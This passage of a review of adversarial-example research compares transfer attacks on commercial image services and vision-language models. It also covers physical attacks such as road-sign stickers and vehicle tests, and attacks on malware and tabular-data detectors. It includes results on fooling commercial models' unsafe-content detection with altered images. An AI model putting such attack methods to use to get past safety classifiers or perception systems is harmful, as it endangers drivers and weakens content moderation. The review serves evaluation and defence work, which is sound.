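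Success rates can mislead in more basic ways. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) reports that the ℓ∞ version of Carlini-Wagner transferred very well in one set of tests, but most of its outputs were blank images, which any model would misclassify. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer on an altered image as a success, including images the target may have misclassified before they were altered. In their tables, the weakest attacks all score about 40% on the adversarially trained network, whatever they score on other networks, which suggests that most of those errors would occur without an attack.

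Papers can also make a new attack look good by comparing it with weak ones. When Wang and colleagues ran the attacks under the same settings, several later methods did worse than VMI-FGSM, an attack from around 2021 whose success rate averaged 52.7% with the surrogate model included. One of the later methods, AI-FGTM, averaged 36.3%.

The perturbation budget matters more than any of these factors. Transfer studies have long used 16/255, twice the usual budget for testing defences. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) notes that recent work is moving to 8/255 and even 4/255, because strong attacks now succeed relatively easily at 16/255. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that even a current method's average success rate on three commercial models falls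 from 60.0% at 16/255 to 28.3% at 8/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

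## Do transferred examples fool commercial systems?

In most transfer experiments, the researchers own both the surrogate and the target, and both models choose between the same classes. A company that sells image recognition usually keeps its model and training data secret, and its labels rarely match anyone else's. Researchers have still fooled commercial services with transferred examples since 2016, with success rates ranging from almost zero to more than 95%, depending on the target, the attack, the size of the change and the definition of success.

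### Amazon, Google and Clarifai in 2016

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked two digit classifiers that ran on Amazon's and Google's servers. They could see only the label each model returned for an image. They trained a surrogate to imitate those labels, starting with 100 MNIST images and doubling the number in each round, which took 800 queries over three rounds. They then ran FGSM on the surrogate with ε = 0.3 and sent 10,000 altered digits to each service.

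Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's misclassified 88.94% when the surrogate was a logistic regression model. After 6,400 queries, the rates with a neural-network surrogate were higher, at 96.78% for Amazon and 97.17% for Google.

Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training set themselves and let each service build a classifier from it automatically, so neither target was a product that anyone used. Both classifiers were only about 92% accurate on clean digits, so some of the errors would have occurred without an attack. Amazon disclosed in its documentation that its model was a form of logistic regression, which is especially easy to fool with FGSM. Google didn't disclose its method.

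In the same study, a neural network was the hardest target for examples made on other kinds of model, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of them. So although the Amazon and Google results show that an outsider can attack a hosted model using only the labels it returns, they are weak evidence about the companies' own image recognisers.

Papernot and colleagues also tried a simple defence on Google's service. They added the adversarial digits to the training data and had Google build a new classifier, which was 91.25% accurate on clean digits. They then trained a new surrogate to imitate this classifier and used it to make more adversarial examples. The classifier got 94.2% of them wrong when the surrogate had been trained with three rounds of queries, and all of them wrong after six rounds.

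Liu and colleagues tested Clarifai, a commercial image recognition service, in the same year. Clarifai used its own training data and labels, and the researchers built their surrogates without querying it. They submitted 400 altered photographs, half made on VGG-16 and half on four networks together. They report that most of the 200 untargeted examples fooled Clarifai, but give no percentage.

Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the targeted examples made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on four networks. It returned labels close to the attacker's chosen class for 2% and 18%, respectively. In one success, the attack was meant to make an image of a viaduct look like a window screen to the classifier, and Clarifai labeled it "window" and "wall".

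The researchers judged these successes by eye because Clarifai's labels didn't correspond to ImageNet's. The changes to the images were also large, typically about 24 brightness levels out of 255 for the VGG-16 examples and 31 for those made with four networks. Part of the advantage of using four networks may therefore come from the larger change.

### Four cloud services in 2022

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. They attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun). The tasks were recognising objects in ImageNet photographs and classifying faces as male or female, though Google's service didn't offer the second.

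For each task, Mao and colleagues took 200 images and altered each one in 180 ways, giving 36,000 examples. The 180 settings combined nine attacks with surrogates that differed in design, depth and training. No attack could change a pixel value by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 brightness levels. The researchers acknowledge that some noise is visible at this limit and describe their experiments as a stress test.

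These services return several labels for each image, each with a confidence score, so Mao and colleagues had to define when an attack succeeded. For a picture of a baseball, one service returned "sports" at 91.7%, "sphere" at 86.7% and "baseball" at 78.9%. They used ten object classes and listed by hand which of each service's labels counted as correct for each class, including broader ones such as "sports". They ignored labels with a confidence below 50% on Google and AWS, or below 10% on Baidu and Aliyun, which tend to give lower scores. They counted an example as misclassified if no correct label remained.

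They also recorded a matching rate, the share of examples for which the service returned the same wrong class as the surrogate. A response can contain both a right and a wrong label, so an example can match without counting as misclassified. The table gives average rates in per cent for the settings with ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Objects misclassified | Objects matching the surrogate's error | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
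|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 | not offered | not offered |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Aliyun | 6.4 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

Aliyun had the lowest misclassification rate for objects but almost the highest matching rate, so a service can resist one attack goal well and another poorly. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures, which depend on the ten classes, the lists of labels and the thresholds.

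The averages could overstate the threat because they include photographs that the service would have got wrong without any attack. They could also understate it, because they describe an attacker who picks a surrogate and an attack at random, and a better-informed attacker could do much more damage.

Mao and colleagues fitted a linear regression to separate the effects of these choices. The next table gives each attack's estimated effect in percentage points, compared with a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern added to every image.

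| Attack | Objects misclassified | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +7.3 | +9.2 | +7.0 |
| PGD, without a random start | +0.3 | +5.6 | +4.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | −4.7 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| DeepFool | −5.0 | −1.3 | +0.8 |

This is roughly the reverse of the order by white-box strength, with FGSM doing the most damage in every column.

The choice of service mattered even more than the choice of attack. On the object task, the service explained 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates, and the attack explained about another 24%. The depth of the ResNet surrogate made no measurable difference there. In a separate test, a VGG-16 surrogate raised the misclassification rate by 7.8 points over the shallower VGG-11, but the deeper VGG-19 gave no improvement. This complicates the finding of Demontis and colleagues that simpler surrogates are better,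 although they measured complexity differently.

With VGG surrogates, FGSM's advantage over the universal perturbation grew to 20.2 points. Adding up the regression's estimates for FGSM on VGG-16 gives misclassification rates of about 45% on Google, 42% on Baidu, 30% on Aliyun and 29% on AWS. These sums are rough because they assume that each choice has the same effect regardless of the other choices. But they suggest that a well-chosen combination could fool AWS about four times as often as a random one.

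### Does FGSM really transfer better?

Mao and colleagues advise companies to test with FGSM first. They suggest that the gradient at the original image, which is all FGSM uses, is probably the most transferable information a surrogate provides. The advice is reasonable for a quick test, but their data don't support this explanation, because the attacks changed the images by very different amounts.

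FGSM moves almost every value by the full 0.1. On one of their 512 × 512 colour photographs, which has 786,432 values, this gives an ℓ2 length of

0.1 × √786,432 = 89

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner minimise the change to the image, and Mao and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner with κ at zero. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on ImageNet, the average ℓ2 change was 0.32. The two lengths come from different networks and searches, so they aren't directly comparable, but a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to dismiss.

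The study's measurements suggest that the size of the change is the main cause. Across the attacks, the ℓ2 length of the change correlated with the misclassification rate at more than 0.8. The correlation for ℓ∞ size was at most 0.41, and it fell slightly below zero once the researchers controlled for ℓ2 length.

They then tested the effect of perturbation size. Without using gradients, they moved every value of an image up or down by 0.1 at random, and repeated this up to 1,000 times until the result fooled the surrogate. The table shows the percentage of object images misclassified. Its figures for the named attacks are estimates that combine each service's average with the regression's effect for that attack.

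| Change | Google | Baidu | AWS | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ±0.1, selected on the surrogate | 39.1 | 36.7 | 16.5 | 25.4 |
| FGSM | 30 | 26 | 14 | 14 |
| PGD | 23 | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 18 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepFool | 18 | 14 | 2 | 1 |

Random noise of the largest permitted size apparently did better than FGSM on all four services, which should not have happened if gradients were the main reason for FGSM's success. In the bottom two rows, ordinary mistakes probably make up much of the misclassification on Google and Baidu (18% and 14%), because changes as small as DeepFool's would be unlikely to fool one photograph in six on a service unrelated to the surrogate.

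The noise result also needs some caution, because it conflicts with Liu and colleagues' result for random noise. Selecting the noise on a surrogate may account for some of the difference, since it favours photographs that are easy to misclassify. The confidence thresholds may account for more, because noise can push a correct label below 50% without making the model prefer a wrong one. Mao and colleagues don't report a result for unselected noise, which would have helped separate these explanations.

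The comparison between FGSM and PGD is fairer, because both attacks had the same ℓ∞ limit and reached it. But PGD's changes are usually smaller in ℓ2, so the larger size of FGSM's changes may again explain some of its seven-point lead.

Raising κ would have made Carlini-Wagner's perturbations closer in size to FGSM's. Mao and colleagues tried this, but it didn't reliably help. With one surrogate, increasing κ from 60 to 200 brought no improvement against AWS. The surrogate's margin for the wrong class predicted success much better when measured in probabilities than in logits.

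Mao and colleagues took their attack code from DEEPSEC, a platform in which Carlini had found serious flaws. They used a later version in which the developers had fixed problems with numerical stability, but Carlini's criticisms went further than that, so some doubt remains about the exact figures. The flaws are unlikely to explain FGSM's lead, however. DEEPSEC's original FGSM was too weak, and a poor Carlini-Wagner search returns larger changes than necessary, which should transfer better. Both faults would have reduced FGSM's lead.

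The study is therefore good evidence that an attacker using ordinary settings in 2022 would have done more damage with FGSM than with DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. It doesn't show that FGSM would still lead if the perturbations were equal in size, and in Petrov and Hospedales's matched comparison it hardly did.

### Commercial vision-language models

Many commercial systems are now vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language instead of returning a list of labels. An attacker can try to make such a model describe something other than what a person sees in the image. The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, a family of public models trained to match images with captions.

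*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven transfer attacks on 24 models, ten of which it classes as frontier commercial models. The study paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated target pictures and limited each change to 16/255. The attacks never queried the models they were meant to fool. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Average of ten models |
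|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| AnyAttack | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| M-Attack | 29.1 | 42.8 | 38.2 | 36.2 |
| FOA-Attack | 35.0 | 50.2 | 48.3 | 44.0 |
| MPCAttack | 43.5 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 64.6 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 46.5 | 76.4 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| O-Attack | 77.2 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 77.1 |

O-Attack is the researchers' own method. It uses the same three CLIP surrogates as M-Attack and FOA-Attack, so better surrogates do not explain its lead over them.

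COA and AnyAttack, both published in 2025, almost never worked. A company that tested GPT-5.4 with only these two would have concluded that it was nearly immune to transferred images, even though another attack with the same budget succeeded three times out of four. None of the seven attacks is FGSM, DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, but a good result against transferred examples from those three would be no more reassuring than one against COA and AnyAttack.

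Nie and colleagues had each model describe both the altered photograph and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success. Under the rating instructions, a score between 0.5 and 0.7 means the descriptions have the same subject, but with some details missing or a different perspective. The near-zero success rates for COA and AnyAttack suggest that this method rarely counts a success by accident.

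But an attack can count as a success without fooling the model completely. One attack was meant to make models identify a toy fire engine as geese on water. Several models described geese beside a colourful dock, which combined the target with remains of the original. In other cases a model called the image surreal, distorted or digitally manipulated. Success rates fell as the researchers raised the threshold for success, and on many models they approached zero at the strictest settings.

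Two further tests don't depend on that judge. In the first, which used ordinary questions about photographs, attacked images reduced the average accuracy of six commercial models from 60.7% to 16.1%. In the second, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had to say whether a picture contained a given kind of unsafe content. The attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Missing unsafe content is more serious than giving a wrong caption, although the test questioned the models directly and not through any company's complete moderation system.

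Giving the model more time to reason didn't help consistently. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack's success rate was 64% with no reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report even higher success rates on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their attack succeeded up to 93% of the time without querying the target model and up to 97% with queries. An attack counted as successful if the model described the target content instead of the original. Both figures are maximums, so they aren't comparable with Nie and colleagues' averages.

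These rates seem much higher than the 2022 rates, even though the goal is harder. Mao and colleagues allowed changes of about 25 brightness levels, and the services returned the surrogate's wrong class at most 10% of the time on average. O-Attack kept its changes within 16 levels and shifted most models' descriptions to match a picture the attacker had chosen. The targets and the definitions of success differ too much to measure the progress exactly, but a developer who relied on the 2022 averages would underestimate what a transfer attack can do now.

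### Where transfer still fails

Attacks succeed much less often when the perturbation budget is smaller. On six of the commercial models, O-Attack's average success rate was 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. M-Attack's rate fell from 39.7% to 12.2% over the same range, and at 8/255 it succeeded on 4% of images with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2% with Kimi K2.5. The frequency-domain attack's results suggest that changes smaller than these seldom transfer to commercial models.

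Some models are also harder to fool than others. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 15.7% of the time on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, compared with an average of 65.5% on the ten frontier models. O-Attack succeeded 49.2% of the time on Seed 2.0 Lite. Nie and colleagues do not identify the cause.

Other studies also find that attacks succeed less often on commercial models. In *ADVEDM* (2025), which concerns models that control robots, two attacks lost roughly 20% and 30% of their success on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, compared with a test in which the attacker knew part of the target. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that direct transfer works less well on commercial models, and reports results for them only in a stronger setting with several surrogates and varied inputs. Such figures alone overstate how often a simple transfer attack works.

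Newer models sometimes resist older attacks better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports a test in which models classified altered image-caption pairs as matching or not. One attack, SGA, succeeded on 69.01% of pairs against GPT-4.1 Nano and 68.57% against GPT-4.1 Mini, but on 32.92% against GPT-5 Nano and 47.44% against GPT-5 Mini. All four are small models, and the test covers only one task.

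M-Attack shows a similar decline. Its developers reported a success rate of "over 90%" against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in the title of their 2025 paper, but Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% on GPT-5.4. Different test conditions may explain part of the drop. Any resistance GPT-5.4 had gained did not extend to O-Attack, which needed no surrogate models beyond those M-Attack used. Nie and colleagues warn that a result for one version of a model, or for one way of accessing it, isn't a measurement of any other.

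## Do the attacks survive cameras, printing and the rules of real data?

In the tests on commercial services, researchers submitted altered images as files. FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner depend on this kind of access, because the attacker sets a value for every pixel and assumes that the model will receive exactly that value. Someone who wants to fool a car's camera can change only an object in front of it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe four obstacles:

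- the distance, angle and lighting keep changing;
- the attacker can alter a road sign but not the background behind it;
- a camera may not register very small changes;
- a printer can't reproduce every colour exactly.

An altered photograph only has to look right to a person, but an altered program must still run, and the entries in an altered database record must still agree with one another.

### Printing and photographing

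Kurakin and colleagues ran the first systematic test with a camera. They used Inception v3 to make adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs, and printed them next to the clean originals on an office printer. They did nothing to prepare the examples for printing. They then photographed the pages with a handheld phone in normal indoor lighting, pointing it roughly straight at the page, and used software to locate, straighten and crop the pictures.

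They compared FGSM with the basic iterative method and with a second iterative attack that targets the class with the lowest predicted probability. Their main measure was the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the model classifies correctly again after they are printed and photographed. The table gives results in per cent for a maximum pixel change of 16 out of 255, with 102 images per test.

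| | FGSM | Basic iterative | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on adversarial files | 36.3 | 28.4 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy on photos of them | 36.4 | 49.0 | 60.0 |
| Accuracy on photos of clean images | 79.8 | 72.9 | 71.1 |
| Destruction rate, random images | 12.5 | 40.4 | 72.2 |
| Destruction rate, images chosen by the attacker | 5.1 | 60.0 | 87.5 |

The attack that was strongest on image files was the weakest once the images were photographed. Each destruction rate for random images is based on fewer than 102 cases, since it counts only successful attacks, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance. All three attacks survived photography less often at smaller budgets. At a budget of 2, photography undid 61.1% of FGSM's successes, and accuracy on photos of the least-likely-class examples was 68.6%, close to the 71.6% for photos of clean images.

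Kurakin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the subtler changes that iterative attacks make. The linear two-pixel classifier shows how blur can undo such a change. Suppose the camera mixes the pixels, so that each recorded value is 80% its own pixel and 20% the other. The clean input (0.6, 0.5) becomes (0.58, 0.52), with a score of 0.86. The minimum-distortion change, (−0.12, 0.16), brings the score to zero without blur but only to 0.25 with blur, because the two pixels change in opposite directions and blurring partly cancels those changes. FGSM with ε = 0.2 brings the blurred score down to 0.02 because its change is larger.

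In the last row of the table, the attacker prints only images that the model already misclassifies with at least 80% confidence. This selection helped FGSM but made both iterative attacks more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence by adjusting pixels to one another very precisely, and that photography disrupts these adjustments. A confident error on the digital image is therefore poor evidence that the example will still fool the model when photographed.

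In tests that applied one distortion at a time by computer, changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of FGSM and basic iterative examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of iterative ones. JPEG compression matters even without a camera because many websites compress uploaded pictures.

The test didn't include DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. Both look for the smallest change that works, so their examples are likely to be at least as fragile as those tested. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) write in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that examples from standard methods, including FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, often stop working after minor transformations.

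An attacker who accounts for printing can do much better. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated Kurakin and colleagues' procedure with six images and a newer phone, at budgets from 2 to 16. Printing destroyed the plain FGSM and PGD changes. When the attack instead computed its loss from the model's predictions on the printed and photographed image, accuracy on the photos fell to zero in many cases. These examples worked poorly as files, so a test on files alone would have missed them. Six images are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a very small change can survive printing.

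### The objection from distance and angle

Kurakin and colleagues photographed flat pages from roughly one position, but a car approaches a sign from far away. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this difference makes most physical attacks harmless. They attacked a traffic-sign classifier and YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a scene. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The table gives destruction rates in per cent. L-BFGS is an older optimisation attack that, like Carlini-Wagner, penalises the size of the change.

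| Target | Attack | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | FGSM | 78 | 82 |
| Detector | Iterative | 32 | 86 |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 51 | 93 |
| Classifier | FGSM | 70 | 22 |
| Classifier | Iterative | 60 | 67 |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 90 | 100 |

Lu and colleagues expected the attacks to weaken with distance. The iterative attack on the detector did, but FGSM on the classifier worked better from further away. They think the camera picked up FGSM's coarser pattern more easily at a distance. They conclude that a physical change works best at one particular distance and loses its effect at others.

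The evidence is thin. At 1.5 metres the detector found only 28% of the clean printed signs, and the classifier recognised only 30%. The published rates are consistent with samples of about 28 signs for the detector and nine for the classifier, so the fall from 70% to 22% may be a difference of only a handful of signs. All three attacks also optimised the change for a single view, so the experiment couldn't show whether an attack designed for many views would fail too. Lu and colleagues left that question open.

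### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues answered it within weeks. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one change that works on average over a whole range of viewing conditions:

maximise over x′: average over T of [ log P(target class | T(x′)) − λ · d(T(x′), T(x)) ]

T is a random transformation, such as a rotation with some added noise. The distance d measures how different the two transformed images look in colour, and λ sets how much that difference counts. Like Carlini-Wagner, the method trades the attacker's goal against the size of the change. Each round has three steps:

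1. Draw a batch of random transformations and apply each one to the current image.
2. Compute the gradient for each result, working back through the transformation to the original pixels.
3. Average the gradients and take a step.

An attack that must work under more conditions usually needs a larger change. In the two-pixel example, the shortest change that works both with and without blur has an ℓ2 length of 0.28, compared with 0.20 for one that only has to work without blur.

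For solid objects, the transformation is the rendering of a coloured surface from some viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues also simulated lighting, camera noise and the colour errors of a 3D printer. The table shows how often Inception v3 gave the randomly chosen target class.

| Test | Views | Target class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 1,000 each | 96.4 |
| 200 textured 3D models, simulated | 100 each | 83.4 |
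| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photos | 82 |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photos | 59 |

The network recognised the turtle correctly in 2% of the photos and the baseball in 10%. Two objects are a small sample, and the attackers had the network's parameters. But the result shows that changes of viewpoint don't protect a model by themselves.

Eykholt and colleagues applied the same principle to road signs. They averaged over real photographs of signs and simulated distortions, restricted the change to chosen areas of the sign, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. To choose the areas, they first let the attack alter the whole sign under a penalty that favours few changes, then looked at where the changes concentrated. This produced black and white stickers meant to pass for graffiti.

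They photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed some of the signs from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the percentage of images in which a network classified the sign as the speed limit the attacker wanted.

| Change to the stop sign | Network | Standing camera | Moving car |
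|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100 | 100 |
| Stickers that form words | LISA-CNN | 66.7 | not reported |
| Black and white blocks | LISA-CNN | 100 | 84.8 |
| Black and white blocks | GTSRB-CNN | 80 | 87.5 |

These figures depend on how the researchers cropped the images. They cut the sign out of every picture by hand before classification, so that the crops matched the clean images used to design the attack. With looser, partly random crops, the black and white blocks produced the chosen speed limit 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still gave some wrong answer in 90% of cases, and GTSRB-CNN in 100%.

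In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) raised a second objection, that a car needs a detector because its camera images don't come cropped to the sign. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' pictures and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Close cropping also removes most of the variation in size and angle that an attack has to survive. A detector's boxes are imprecise, so the pattern's position within them shifts.

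This objection was correct about those stickers, but not about detectors in general. Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), from the same group, presented physical objects that fooled both detectors, although the changes had to be large. Eykholt and colleagues also reported fooling YOLO with an improved version of their method. The original stickers had failed on detectors because they weren't designed for them, much as weak attacks fail on defences that an adaptive attack later breaks.

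Newer networks still have this weakness. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used Eykholt and colleagues' method to make two printed bars that covered about 19% of a real speed-limit sign. Four networks, including two transformers, classified the sign from four distances and were right in 6 of 16 cases. A proposed defence raised the number of correct answers to 12. The attack was computed on other models, so an attacker with the parameters of these networks might do better.

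### Tests on vehicles

A wrong label from one network doesn't necessarily make a car err. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader, using printed speed-limit signs under real driving conditions. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) mentions that researchers at the Chinese company Tencent made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes by putting a few stickers on the road.

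Such successes don't carry over reliably from one car to another. A published attack can work every time against one function of one commercial system, yet average success across commercial systems is much lower than the academic results suggest. Poor transfer between detectors is one cause. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, simulated an older attack that optimises individual pixels until a detector detects a stop sign where there is none. It succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector used to make it but usually less than 5% on others, and averaged 17.0% over eight detectors.

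Another likely cause is that many commercial sign readers store a sign's location once they have detected it, which makes real signs harder to hide and false signs easier to create. An attacker who wants to hide a real stop sign has to prevent every detection, because a single one puts the sign in memory. An attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign may need only one bad frame. Suppose the camera takes 20 frames on the approach and each frame is independent. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames hides it in all 20 only 0.9²⁰ = 12% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign in 10% of frames succeeds at least once 88% of the time. Real frames aren't independent and a system may require several detections, so these figures are only illustrative, but the success rate per frame can be far from the success rate per drive.

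Ma and colleagues tested false signs on cars from two leading brands. They used an image generator to produce pictures that resemble logos or street art but which a sign reader classifies as a particular sign. The cars drove past each picture ten times. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a sign remembered from one run couldn't count as a success in the next. A "5 km/h" or "children crossing" sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of all runs.

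The display doesn't show whether the car would have braked, so the researchers tested that in a simulator. Their false stop sign stopped the car in all ten runs, while three variants of older attacks never did. The older pixel attack worked only from about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to react, while the new pictures worked from 30 metres. The new pictures have no original image and no perturbation budget, so a model's accuracy under FGSM or its Carlini-Wagner distance gives hardly any information about its resistance to them.

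The rest of the driving system can also keep a detector's errors from affecting how the car drives. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three published attacks on four detectors in a model of the whole system, including object tracking between frames, route planning and vehicle control. According to the summary in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects could still have no effect on the car's behaviour. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), in which several pedestrians carry parts of an adversarial pattern, also reports cases where the attacked model often detected a stop sign but the vehicle didn't stop.

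This should give developers little comfort. The 2023 work traced the earlier failures to attacks that ignored everything beyond the detector, so it designed one for the whole driving system. Simulator results, on the other hand, can overstate the danger. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) designed a vehicle camouflage pattern in a simulator and then put it on a 1:18 model car. It succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the type of model attacked, which was lower than in simulation. The paper attributes the gap to differences between simulated and real scenes.

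Some recent physical attacks have little in common with small pixel changes. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) uses an infrared display to make sign classifiers fail. A University of Florida article, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), describes black and white stripes that make a vehicle or robot misjudge the distance to an obstacle.

### Programs that must still run

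A digital attack on a malware detector can fail even when no camera is involved. A detector usually converts a program into a list of numbers describing its features, such as the system functions it calls, and classifies the list. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, distinguishes feature-space attacks, which change the numbers in the list, from problem-space attacks, which change the program itself. FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner usually work in feature space. The conversion from program to features is usually neither reversible nor differentiable, so an attacker can't simply turn the altered numbers back into a program or compute gradients through the conversion.

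There may not even be a program to find. *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks detectors that examine sequences of function calls, notes that some points in the feature space don't correspond to any working program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out what a real attack has to satisfy:

- the attacker must have a way to make the change, such as inserting code;
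- the program must keep its original behaviour;
- the change must survive preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code;
- the result must look plausible to anyone who inspects it.

The same paper introduces side-effect features, which change as a by-product when the attacker inserts something else. A small made-up detector shows how much these rules can matter. It has three yes-or-no features: u, network calls that the malware needs; b, code from a well-known harmless library; and c, compressed code. It flags a program when this score is positive:

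s = 0.9u − 0.6b + 0.4c − 0.4

The malware has u = 1 and b = c = 0, so its score is 0.5. A feature-space attack can set u to 0, which lowers the score to −0.4 and counts as a success, but the resulting program would no longer do its job. Adding the library alone would lower the score to −0.1, which also evades the detector. But if the library always comes with compressed code, c becomes 1 too, the score is 0.3, and the detector still flags the program. In that case no permitted change works, although changing a single feature would count as a success in a feature-space test.

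*Phantomware* (2026) states formally that no attack algorithm can succeed on a piece of malware if the detector catches every working variant of it. Accuracy under a feature-space attack is therefore not a reliable upper bound on robust accuracy. If some of the attack's successes don't correspond to any working program, the detector's accuracy against real malware may be higher than measured. It may also be lower, because a real attacker can add large amounts of harmless code and need not stay within ε.

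Requiring valid inputs makes attacks harder but not impossible. Aryal and colleagues describe attacks that evaded detectors by changing a few bytes in a file's header or inserting bytes that have no effect when the program runs. One of these attacks used gradients against a neural network. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that only attacks on actual programs represent the real level of threat, and that a defender should train on such attacks too. The 2019 paper counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years. Roughly 40 of them concerned malware, and many of those altered only the features given to the model, not actual programs.

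### Records that must obey their constraints

Tables of data have similar rules. In a loan application, the monthly payment has to match the amount, interest rate and term, and an applicant can't change their date of birth. FGSM changes every scaled entry by the same amount regardless of these rules, so a bank's software would reject many of the records it produces. According to *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), only one earlier line of work on tabular attacks had handled relations between entries. Others had handled simpler rules, such as which entries an attacker can change and what values they can take.

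An earlier version, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), explains how to adapt PGD. The attack adds a penalty for each broken rule to its loss, so it searches for records that are both misclassified and valid. It changes only the entries an attacker could change, and rounds whole-number entries back towards their original values. A separate checker tests the finished record against every rule. The full method runs two such gradient attacks, then a slower search that needs no gradients. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) used this combination to test recent models, with the unaltered data as a control.

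*CaFA* (2025) infers the rules from the data when nobody has written them down. It then attacks the model and uses a logic solver to move any invalid altered records to nearby valid ones. It counts an attack as successful only if the altered record fools the model and satisfies the rules. If an attack fooled a model on 90 of 100 records but only 20 of those 90 were valid, its success rate would be 20% by this measure and 90% by the usual one. By the stricter measure, CaFA had a higher success rate than ordinary PGD and two earlier constrained attacks, and it required less effort from the attacker.

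The result depends on having the right rules. *CaFA* treats patterns in a sample of data as constraints, and some of these may be coincidences that a real record could break. Other evaluators have derived their rules less formally. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists an iterative version of FGSM for network intrusion data, with constraints that came from visual inspection. A test can miss real attacks if its rules are too strict, or count impossible records as successes if rules are missing. Testers who report a feasible success rate should therefore also publish the rules they used.

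## What do real attackers do, and which way does a laboratory score err?

Most of the attacks described so far come from researchers. People who evade machine-learning systems for profit usually have easier methods that look little like FGSM, DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. A poor score on these three attacks can therefore overstate the danger from such people, and a good score can understate it.

### Rules that few attackers follow

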